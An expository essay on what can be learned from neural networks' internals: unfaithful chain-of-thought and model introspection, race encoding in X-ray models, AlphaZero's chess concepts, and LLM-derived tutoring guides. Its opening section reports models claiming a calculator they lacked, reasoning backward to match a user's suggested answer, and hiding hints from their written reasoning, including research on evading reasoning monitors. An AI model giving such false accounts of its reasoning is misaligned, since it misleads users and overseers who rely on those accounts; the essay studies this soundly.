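Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. They predict each new word from the text so far, including their own reasoning, so they can use an earlier line as a premise or correct it later. Written reasoning can therefore be an explicit representation that the model makes at run time. People can read it without analyzing the network's internals, but they can't tell from reading it alone whether it determines the answer.

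Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that this was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had worked this out from the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace showed only a guess.

In the third example, the user asked for a calculation with the same cosine and said they had got 4 by hand. The model would next have to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The written steps appear to run from the cosine to the final answer, but the model had worked backward from the answer to the cosine. Weakening the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

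The researchers also changed the number that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the written steps always led to the new suggestion. In the square root problem, the model always gave 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the right answer, although some responses included second-guessing. An auditor could run this test without access to the model's weights.

These are three chosen examples, so they can't show how often written reasoning misleads. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

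Chen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99 per cent of the questions. In most versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed what the model had learned.

A model may leave out a cause of its answer, such as a professor's opinion, and still rely on the arguments it lists. A model could also answer the questions in these tests without writing anything, and following a hint takes no work. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In long multiplication, for example, a model that has to write down the partial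 products can reach the answer only through them. Written steps therefore deserve more weight when the model needed them, which a reader can test by deleting or altering a line and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Reports about internal states

Haiku's account of its sum leaves open whether any model can report on its own activations. A correct report would not settle the question either, because a model might describe its workings correctly from what it has read about language models, or guess its own "thoughts" from the text it has just produced. An experiment to test this ability needs an internal state that the model could not infer from either source.

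Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku, created such states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The main experiment had these steps:

1. Record the activations that a word or an idea produces in the model, and subtract those that unrelated words produce. What remains is a pattern for that idea.
2. Start a new conversation that doesn't mention the idea, and tell the model that researchers sometimes insert thoughts into its activations.
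3. Add the pattern to the model's activations and ask whether it notices an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Compare the answers with those from conversations in which nobody inserted anything.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the idea in about 20 per cent of trials when the pattern was inserted at the best strength and in the best layer. It almost never reported an inserted thought when there was none, so the successes were not lucky guesses. In many successful trials, the model said it had noticed something before writing any word related to the idea, so it could not have been drawing on its own text.

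In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word at the start of the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for that word to the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations.

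These results establish a kind of causal link that nobody has found between Haiku's addition and its explanation. The link is unreliable, since even under the best conditions the model missed the idea four times out of five. It also concerns an idea that is strongly active at the time, which is much simpler to report than a procedure. To report how it adds, a model would have to represent the steps its weights carry out, and an active idea of "6" or "95" does not contain those steps.

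### Knowing the strategy and failing to apply it

Haiku can add but misdescribes how it does so. Models can also fail in the opposite way, like Ryle's chess player who recites every maxim and still plays badly. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, tested two OpenAI models on problems about rival cafés in a seaside resort. Tourists choose a café by adding the trouble of walking there to the price and picking the lower total. In one problem, the model had to infer a rival's costs from its prices, and in another it had to use the results of a period's trading to work out what had changed.

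For three such problems, Singh recorded separately whether a model identified the right principle and whether it applied it correctly. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers. Singh independently scored a quarter of all the answers in the study, and 176 of these 180 scores matched GPT-5.2's exactly. The models answered either without help or with an instruction to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide. Each percentage in the table comes from 27 answers.

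| | GPT-4.1-mini, no help | GPT-4.1-mini, separate stages | GPT-5-mini, no help | GPT-5-mini, separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right principle | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| Right execution | 0% | 3.7% | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Gap listed by Singh | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 14.8% |

GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in nearly a third of its answers but applied it correctly only once under any of the five conditions in the study. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did better. But on a problem about whether the trouble of walking rose with distance or with the square of the distance, it often made the right comparison and then drew the wrong conclusion.

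Singh's claim that working in separate stages "fully closes" the gap for GPT-5-mini is stronger than the figures support. Singh bases it on equal rates for principle and execution, but the rates met partly because the model identified the right principle less often than it had without help, and the gain in execution was only two answers out of 27. The study still lists a gap of 14.8 per cent, or four answers. If these answers had the right principle and the wrong execution, as the other figures suggest, then four others must have had the right execution without the right principle. Equal totals can hide both kinds of failure, so an examiner has to compare the stated principle with the execution in each answer.

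## X-ray models that can tell a patient's race

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray very accurately, which most radiologists had assumed was almost impossible. Later research has only partly explained how. The researchers who worked out how networks add could compare their findings with textbook trigonometry, but no textbook explains how to tell race from an X-ray. A network trained to find disease might pick up the same information, which could affect its diagnoses. Judy Gichoya, the radiologist who led the main study, warned in a statement from Emory University (2022) that radiologists would not be able to tell if this happened.

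### Accuracy across hospitals and body parts

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on images labelled with patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category rather than a biological one. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. For the label "Black", the AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

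| Images | Source | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | Emory (Atlanta) | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays | Trained on one of these three, tested on another | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | National lung screening trial | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans | Trained on that trial, tested on two other collections | 0.87 and 0.90 |
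| Neck X-rays | Emory | 0.92 |
| Hand X-rays | Digital Hand Atlas | 0.91 (0.87 in another of the article's tables) |
| Mammograms | Emory | 0.81 |

The networks stayed accurate on images from hospitals that were not in their training data, so they had not just learned the practices of one radiology department. In a later comparison, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a probe on the activations of a medical AI model judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays better than three radiologists who each had more than ten years' experience.

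### Explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from the suspected cause alone, and they checked whether the networks could still recognise race without relying on it.

| Suspected cause | Prediction from the cause alone | Prediction from images |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | 0.55 from body-mass index | 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index |
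| Disease | 0.57 to 0.61 from the diagnoses | 0.94 among patients with no abnormal finding |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 from mammograms |
| Bone density | Not tested | 0.94 to 0.96 after clipping the brightest parts |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 | Above 0.95 |

These tests rule out each cause as the main explanation, but some are weaker than they look. The researchers acknowledge that clipping the bright parts may have left some bone visible. They also report an AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on images in which disease was equally common in every group. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, which may explain some of the drop, but this result still makes disease more plausible as a partial cause than the rest of the table does.

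The researchers then looked for the part of the image that revealed race. They divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that the network didn't need any particular one, because most squares were enough on their own for almost the same accuracy as the whole image. This differs from the airliner cockpit, where the weight display and the speed booklet held different pieces of the answer and the crew needed both.

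Filtering the images did not isolate the information either. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark but removes fine detail. Networks trained on such images did well until the blur was severe. A high-pass filter leaves only edges and texture. The networks still recognised race in high-pass images in which the radiologists on the team couldn't see any anatomy, or even tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Accuracy was above chance even when the researchers shrank the images to 4 by 4 pixels.

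### Where the information may come from

Later researchers looked more closely at how hospitals take X-rays. William Lotter reported in 2024 that the settings and positions used for a chest X-ray influence what a network infers about race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) lists the view, the direction in which the beam crosses the chest, as a major contributor. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Staff often use a portable machine to X-ray very ill patients in bed from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If one racial group is X-rayed in bed more often, the view carries some information about race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks trained on images from a single machine still recognised race, but staff can use the same machine differently for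 different patients.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2023 finding by J. L. Burns and colleagues that a classifier can recognise race just from the number of pixels of each shade of grey. Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.50), but two images can have the same average brightness and very different mixes of light and dark.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the search. They trained a network to recognise race and selected X-rays that it classified, with more than 95 per cent confidence, as coming from White or Asian patients. A system of AI models then described how the two sets differed. For White patients it listed medical devices, such as an implanted port whose tube ended at a particular point near the heart, and abnormalities such as a large hernia. Seven of the ten main differences for Asian patients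 concerned normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

Shen and colleagues conclude that networks recognise race largely through non-biological factors, but one comparison of two groups can't support so broad a conclusion. The system listed differences between the sets of images, but nobody removed the devices from the images to see whether the network's predictions changed. On a test with known answers, the system's top-ranked answer was right only 47 per cent of the time. Devices also can't explain how networks succeed on images with no recognisable structures.

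The source of information about race varies with the type of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks recognised race in magnetic resonance images of the heart mainly from fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images but fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex well but race less well. The race predictions did not generalise well to another institution and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that vary with race.

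Networks can also infer social circumstances from X-rays. Chi-Yu Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted patients' type of health insurance from normal chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.70 in the Boston collection and 0.68 in the Stanford one. They found that age, race and sex were unlikely to explain this result.

Imaging practice therefore explains part of the effect in chest X-rays, but these findings don't show how much. Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of at most 0.65 by combining patient characteristics, while the networks reached 0.97 or more. The later work has identified contributors to that difference but has not accounted for all of it.

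### Reading information out of a model

The networks in the first table were trained to recognise race, but a hospital would use one trained to recognise disease. To test whether a diagnostic network also carries information about race, researchers freeze its weights and train a probe to predict race from its activations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for several diagnoses in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, and could predict race, age and sex from the network's last layer before the diagnosis.

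The amount of information about race varies between models. Sutariya and Petersen's probe reached an AUC of only 0.64 for race on a carefully trained chest X-ray model. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports about 0.8 for networks that measure breast density, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to recognise race. The density networks scored about the same whether or not their training images came from patients of different races.

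A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose two models check X-rays for fluid around the lungs, and both reduce each X-ray to two numbers, one for shadow at the base of the lung and one for contrast. The hospital uses different machines for two groups of patients, A and B, so contrast is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Each model reports fluid if its score is above 2.5.

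| Patient | Group | Fluid? | Shadow | Contrast | First model's score: shadow | Second model's score: shadow + 2 × contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | A | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | B | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | B | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first model is right about all four patients, and the second gives patient 2 a false alarm. A probe with the rule "contrast above 0.5 means group A" identifies every patient's group in both models, although only the second model uses contrast.

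Researchers check the probe with a control task, replacing the real labels with arbitrary ones. Suppose they label patients 1 and 4 "heads" and patients 2 and 3 "tails". A simple probe that divides the patients with one straight line on a plot of shadow against contrast can get at most three of these labels right. A more powerful probe could memorise all four, so its success with the real groups would be poor evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues discuss this check as "selectivity", the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control.

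A removal test is an intervention on the model. In the example, the researchers set contrast to 0.5 for everyone. The first model's scores stay the same, but the second model's scores become 4, 2, 4 and 2, and the false alarm disappears. This shows that the second model was using contrast.

Removal is harder in a real network, where no single number represents race. Researchers may remove too little, because the information also exists in another form, or too much, because the patterns that distinguish the groups overlap with signs of disease. A useful control is to remove a random pattern of the same size and measure the damage.

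### Do diagnostic models use race?

In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that models wrongly classified patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race in producing such differences. But they did not test this, and they acknowledge that their study established no new differences in performance.

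Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, were more cautious. They pointed out that it was unclear how to tell whether a model uses the information it carries. As Sutariya and Petersen recount, Glocker's team found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in one trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose disease had added little or none. The differences in missed diagnoses also tended to disappear when the team compared groups with similar ages, sexes and diseases.

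Yang and colleagues agree that a model may carry information without using it, but conclude that diagnostic models do use demographic shortcuts. They compared many versions of each model and found that the easier it was to read a patient's group from a model, the more its error rates differed between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that classify patients as healthy, and 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs.

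We would expect this correlation if the models use demographic information, but it could have other causes. If a disease is more common in one group, a model that is very sensitive to signs of that disease will both reveal the group and produce different scores for its members. Brown and colleagues propose a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They train a network to predict both the diagnosis and the patient characteristic, which lets them vary how strongly the network encodes the characteristic and see whether the unfairness changes too.

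Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a removal test on 230,697 images from the Boston hospital. For race it worked like this:

1. Run each X-ray through a frozen model and record the list of numbers that it produces.
2. Calculate how these numbers differ on average between Black and White patients, and subtract that difference.
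3. Train a new classifier to detect a condition from the remaining information.
4. Compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the original numbers.

They repeated this for 24 patient characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six models.

| Characteristic | AUC of a probe for it | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
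| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of the three characteristics, the probe was least accurate for heart failure, but removing information about heart failure hurt the classifiers most. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up, which are among the findings the classifiers had to detect. Across all the combinations, the strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much removal mattered. The probe's accuracy explained very little more.

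Kim and colleagues' method removes only the information about race that a simple, linear classifier could use. A more powerful probe could still read race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex diagnostic model might use it too. They also trained a new classifier after each removal, and that classifier could make up for the loss by relying on other features. The small fall shows that these classifiers did not need the removed information, but it leaves open whether any diagnostic model uses race.

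### Ranking patients and setting a threshold

Kim and colleagues found that diagnostic AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. Removing race from the six models barely changed this gap, which went from 0.071 to 0.070, so unequal accuracy alone is not evidence that a model uses race.

Part of that gap is probably chance. The difference between the best and worst of several groups can't be negative, so random variation always pushes it above zero. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this in 117 chest X-ray models. In the Boston collection, the typical racial difference in AUC was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance. None of the 117 differences was statistically significant, although the test could have missed a moderate one.

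They did find significant differences in false alarms. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and its makers choose the threshold above which an image is reported as diseased. If one group's scores are all higher, the model can rank patients within each group equally well and still give the higher-scoring group more false alarms. In the Boston collection, 107 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference, typically 12 extra false alarms for every 100 images without the condition. In the Stanford collection, 54 models did, with a typical difference of 6.

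Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they used an image-processing network with random weights and trained only the final classifier. These differences can therefore arise even when the image-processing network has not learned to extract race. The final classifier could still use racial information that passes through the random weights, so the result does not show whether race influences the diagnosis.

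A hospital can reduce this kind of difference by changing thresholds, without retraining the model or finding the cause. Lotfinia and colleagues note that Lotter reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. This method doesn't require knowing the patient's race.

### Removing the information and changing hospitals

Yang and colleagues also tried training methods that discourage a network from encoding demographic information. In one, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's activations, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. On new patients from the hospital that supplied the training images, such methods could close the gaps in error rates between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. In some cases, however, the reliability of the fairer models' predicted probabilities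 varied more between groups.

The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. One model trained at Stanford had almost equal error rates for men and women there. On the Boston images, its rate of wrongly classifying patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

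However, removing information did help on average. Across 42 tests on outside data, models from which a probe could read the least demographic information were fairer than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, but they subtracted a pattern from finished networks, while Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks, which may have learned to rely on other signs of disease.

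Sutariya and Petersen changed the images instead, either cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs or blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them. Neither method had much effect on how well a probe could predict race at the original hospital, but with both, the probe performed worse at the second one.

| Images | Probe's AUC for race, second hospital | Diagnostic AUC, second hospital | Average racial difference in diagnostic AUC, second hospital |
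|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out removed the most racial information but made diagnosis worse and didn't narrow the difference between groups. Cropping gave better results for both diagnosis and the difference between groups, though its benefits were small.

### What an auditor can establish

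An auditor can measure unequal errors without knowing which features of an X-ray the model uses. The auditor needs the model's scores, the correct diagnoses and a record of each patient's race, which is why Gichoya and colleagues want medical image collections to include self-reported race where possible. With these, the auditor can check whether the model ranks patients less accurately in one group or makes more errors for that group at the shared threshold. Less accurate ranking calls for a better model, while changing the threshold may fix the unequal errors.

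With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a probe to read race from them, compare it with a probe for an untrained network, and test whether diagnoses change when information is removed to make race harder to read. If diagnoses change more than they do after a random removal, the model probably depends on race or on something closely linked to it. If they don't change, the auditor has ruled out only the kinds of use that the method could remove. A model that carries racial information but can't use it has no explicit representation of race by the definition used for the shop tills, even though an outsider can read race from its activations.

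Not knowing the source of the information matters most when conditions change. An auditor who knew that a model relied on the X-ray view could predict what would happen if a hospital took more images at the bedside. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to retest the model at each new hospital and whenever a hospital's machines or patient mix change. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI on outside data before selling it.

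## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The radiologists on Gichoya's team could not see what the X-ray networks used to recognise race. Experts have a better chance of learning from a machine in chess, where programs have outplayed every human for more than two decades and anyone can test a suggested move by playing on from it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without human games or advice. Researchers have since searched its network for ideas that human players lack, and tried to teach some to four of the world's best players.

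### A network and a search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program with two main parts. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). A search procedure uses these numbers to explore lines of play:

1. It follows a line of moves from the current position. It favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried.
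2. When the line reaches a position it has not yet examined, it gets the network's probabilities and value for that position.
3. It adds this value to the running average for every move on the line, then returns to step 1.
4. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 per cent and move B 20 per cent. The search first explores mostly A, but evaluations of the positions after A average −0.2, while those after B average +0.3. The search therefore shifts to B. By the end, 80 per cent of the lines searched begin with B, so the program plays it.

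AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v the value the network predicted, p its move probabilities, π the share of the search that each move received, and θ the weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when p matches π, so in the example training pushes the probability of B from 20 per cent towards 80. The network gradually learns to produce immediately the preferences that the search took longer to reach. The third term keeps the weights small.

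| Knowledge | Where AlphaZero holds it |
|---|---|
| How the pieces move, and how to search | In code that people wrote and the program executes |
| Where the pieces are now | In a stored record of the position |
| How the lines tried so far have turned out | In a tree of moves and averages, which the search builds and revises |
| Which moves deserve attention, and who stands better | In the network's weights |

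The network's value for a position is an explicit representation, because the search uses it as a premise and can revise it after looking further ahead. The knowledge that makes the network rate one position higher than another is tacit.

AlphaZero's skill at a particular game is partly in its weights and partly in its search. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same design learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that play became considerably worse when the network chose moves without the search. The network's two outputs can also disagree, with the probabilities favouring a winning move while the value predicts a loss.

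### Searching for concepts without labels

McGrath and colleagues had already shown, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. But researchers can train a probe only for a concept they already know how to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted concepts that people do not have, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of labels:

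1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, which means that the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the other. From AlphaZero's games, pick positions where the two versions prefer different moves.
2. Run the search on each position. Keep the line of play it prefers and several inferior lines that branch off at different points.
3. Record the network's activations for every position in these lines.
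4. Find a direction in the activations that gives the preferred line a higher score than the inferior ones at every step, using as few units as possible. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the preferred line should score lower.

A two-unit network illustrates the last step. Suppose the preferred line produces the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while an inferior line produces (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The first unit is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the direction (1, 0) separates the lines. The direction (1, 1) also separates them, with totals of 4 against 2 and 6 against 4. The method selects (1, 0) because it uses only one unit.

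The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units each, so a direction can easily separate a few lines of play by coincidence. They therefore tested whether each concept was useful beyond the position it came from. They collected other positions that fit the same direction, called prototypes, and trained a student on some of them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than a fifth of such positions. They considered a concept teachable if the student then did better on prototypes it had not seen. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

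The second filter was for novelty. The activations in one late layer spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. That removed another 27.1 per cent. The comparison may favour AlphaZero, because the concepts came from its games. It also measures only what appears in human games, so it may miss ideas that grandmasters know but rarely get to play.

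### Four players and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters all hold or have held a world championship title. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and had to find the best move. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

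| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could shift that average) of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average must give one of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it comes from only four people.

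The study also had no control group for the grandmasters, though it had one for the student networks. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last rounds, but there were so few per concept that the later ones could well have been easier. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as to look for quiet, odd-looking moves when the answers come from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. A second group of strong players could study AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions and then take the same final test. If they improved as much, the concepts would have added nothing.

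### A statement or a skill?

Two puzzles for one concept show what the players had to learn. In the first, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first placed the bishop where Black would push a pawn to chase it away, then moved it to the same central square. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king. In the main line, White later gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Unlike the early queen moves of Dennett's program, this sacrifice is good play, because White stands better once Black's pawn has moved. White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

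In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by moving pieces to better squares. They admit that it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common. They also looked for links to concepts that people have named, and found them with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player could not work out which move to make from any of this, since most grandmasters already try to improve their pieces and exploit weaknesses.

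The players therefore received the best moves and likely replies for particular positions, but no statement of the concept. Merely memorising those moves would not have helped them in the last round, so if the improvement is real, they acquired a skill. They could explain parts of it. One wrote that the queen move in the second puzzle stops a knight from advancing and protects a pawn, which are good reasons for that move but don't define the concept. These players may have gained some skill without learning a maxim, unlike Ryle's weak player, who knew the maxims but lacked the skill.

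*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, also reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. For those puzzles, players had to learn to trust an idea they could already find. The published article similarly suggests that AlphaZero differs from people partly in how much weight it gives to material and how readily it switches from one side of the board to the other.

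It is also uncertain whether the directions in the network cause AlphaZero to play this way. In the preprint, the researchers changed AlphaZero's play by strengthening some directions in its activations, but they did this only for concepts that people had already labelled. For the new concepts, the evidence is that the directions can be used to select positions that networks, and perhaps people, can learn from.

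### Are the valuable abilities the ones that rules miss?

The difficulty of naming these concepts seems to support Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. LLMs are large language models, and Cheng's main argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of rules, readable by people, that describes what the model does with every input.
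3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a program like MYCIN that applies rules drawn from specialists.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture. The fourth step is the weak one, because the fact that past expert systems were weaker than today's models does not show that every possible set of rules would be. The trouble MYCIN's team had in drawing knowledge out of doctors helps explain why those systems were weaker. A set of rules that fully described a language model would by definition do whatever the model does, though it might be far too long for anyone to use.

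Even if no complete set of rules exists, the conclusion doesn't follow, because rules might cover nearly everything valuable and miss only some rare inputs. In chess, for example, the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017 judged positions by features people had written down, such as pawn structure and king safety, and combined them with a fast search. It was far stronger than any human. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and lost none while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network had learned something valuable that Stockfish's rules lacked. But the other 72 games were draws, so the rules had captured a great deal too.

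Cheng's second argument uses the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force already applied. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules cannot express variables that continuously affect one another, so the butcher's knowledge cannot be written down even in principle. But the speed of a steam engine and the angle of its governor's arms also affect each other continuously, and van Gelder's equations describe them in a few lines. Cheng concedes elsewhere that a thick enough manual could in theory cover everything, which makes the obstacle a practical one.

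The chess study supports a weaker version of Cheng's view, that some valuable skills are hard to define in a useful way. It also counts against the claim that people can acquire such skills only through extensive practice, since the grandmasters improved after only 12 to 16 worked examples, if the scores are reliable. However, their decades of earlier practice may partly explain why so few examples were enough.

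### A model that writes down what experts do

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They studied how tutors respond to young children's math mistakes. In one exchange, a pupil says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. A novice tutor praises the attempt and awards a point. An expert praises it too, then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

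Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 exchanges, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It wrote eight steps, which included beginning by acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead the pupil to find the mistake.

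They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored mathematics and assigned them at random to five groups. They excluded those who did not follow the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. Everyone saw three examples of expert replies and wrote replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average distance between experts' and novices' scores.

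| Guide the novices received | Experts' lead over novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the exchanges but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the exchanges with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts. They clearly outscored novices with the interview guide on caring, but on usefulness the difference was too small to rule out chance. This bears on the claim about unstated knowledge, because experts can easily say "praise the pupil's effort." The interview guide includes encouraging and motivating the pupil, but only as two entries in long lists of options. GPT-4o turned them into instructions that a beginner could follow at once. When it had to use three steps, its guide was no better than the experts', which suggests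 that the form of the advice made much of the difference.

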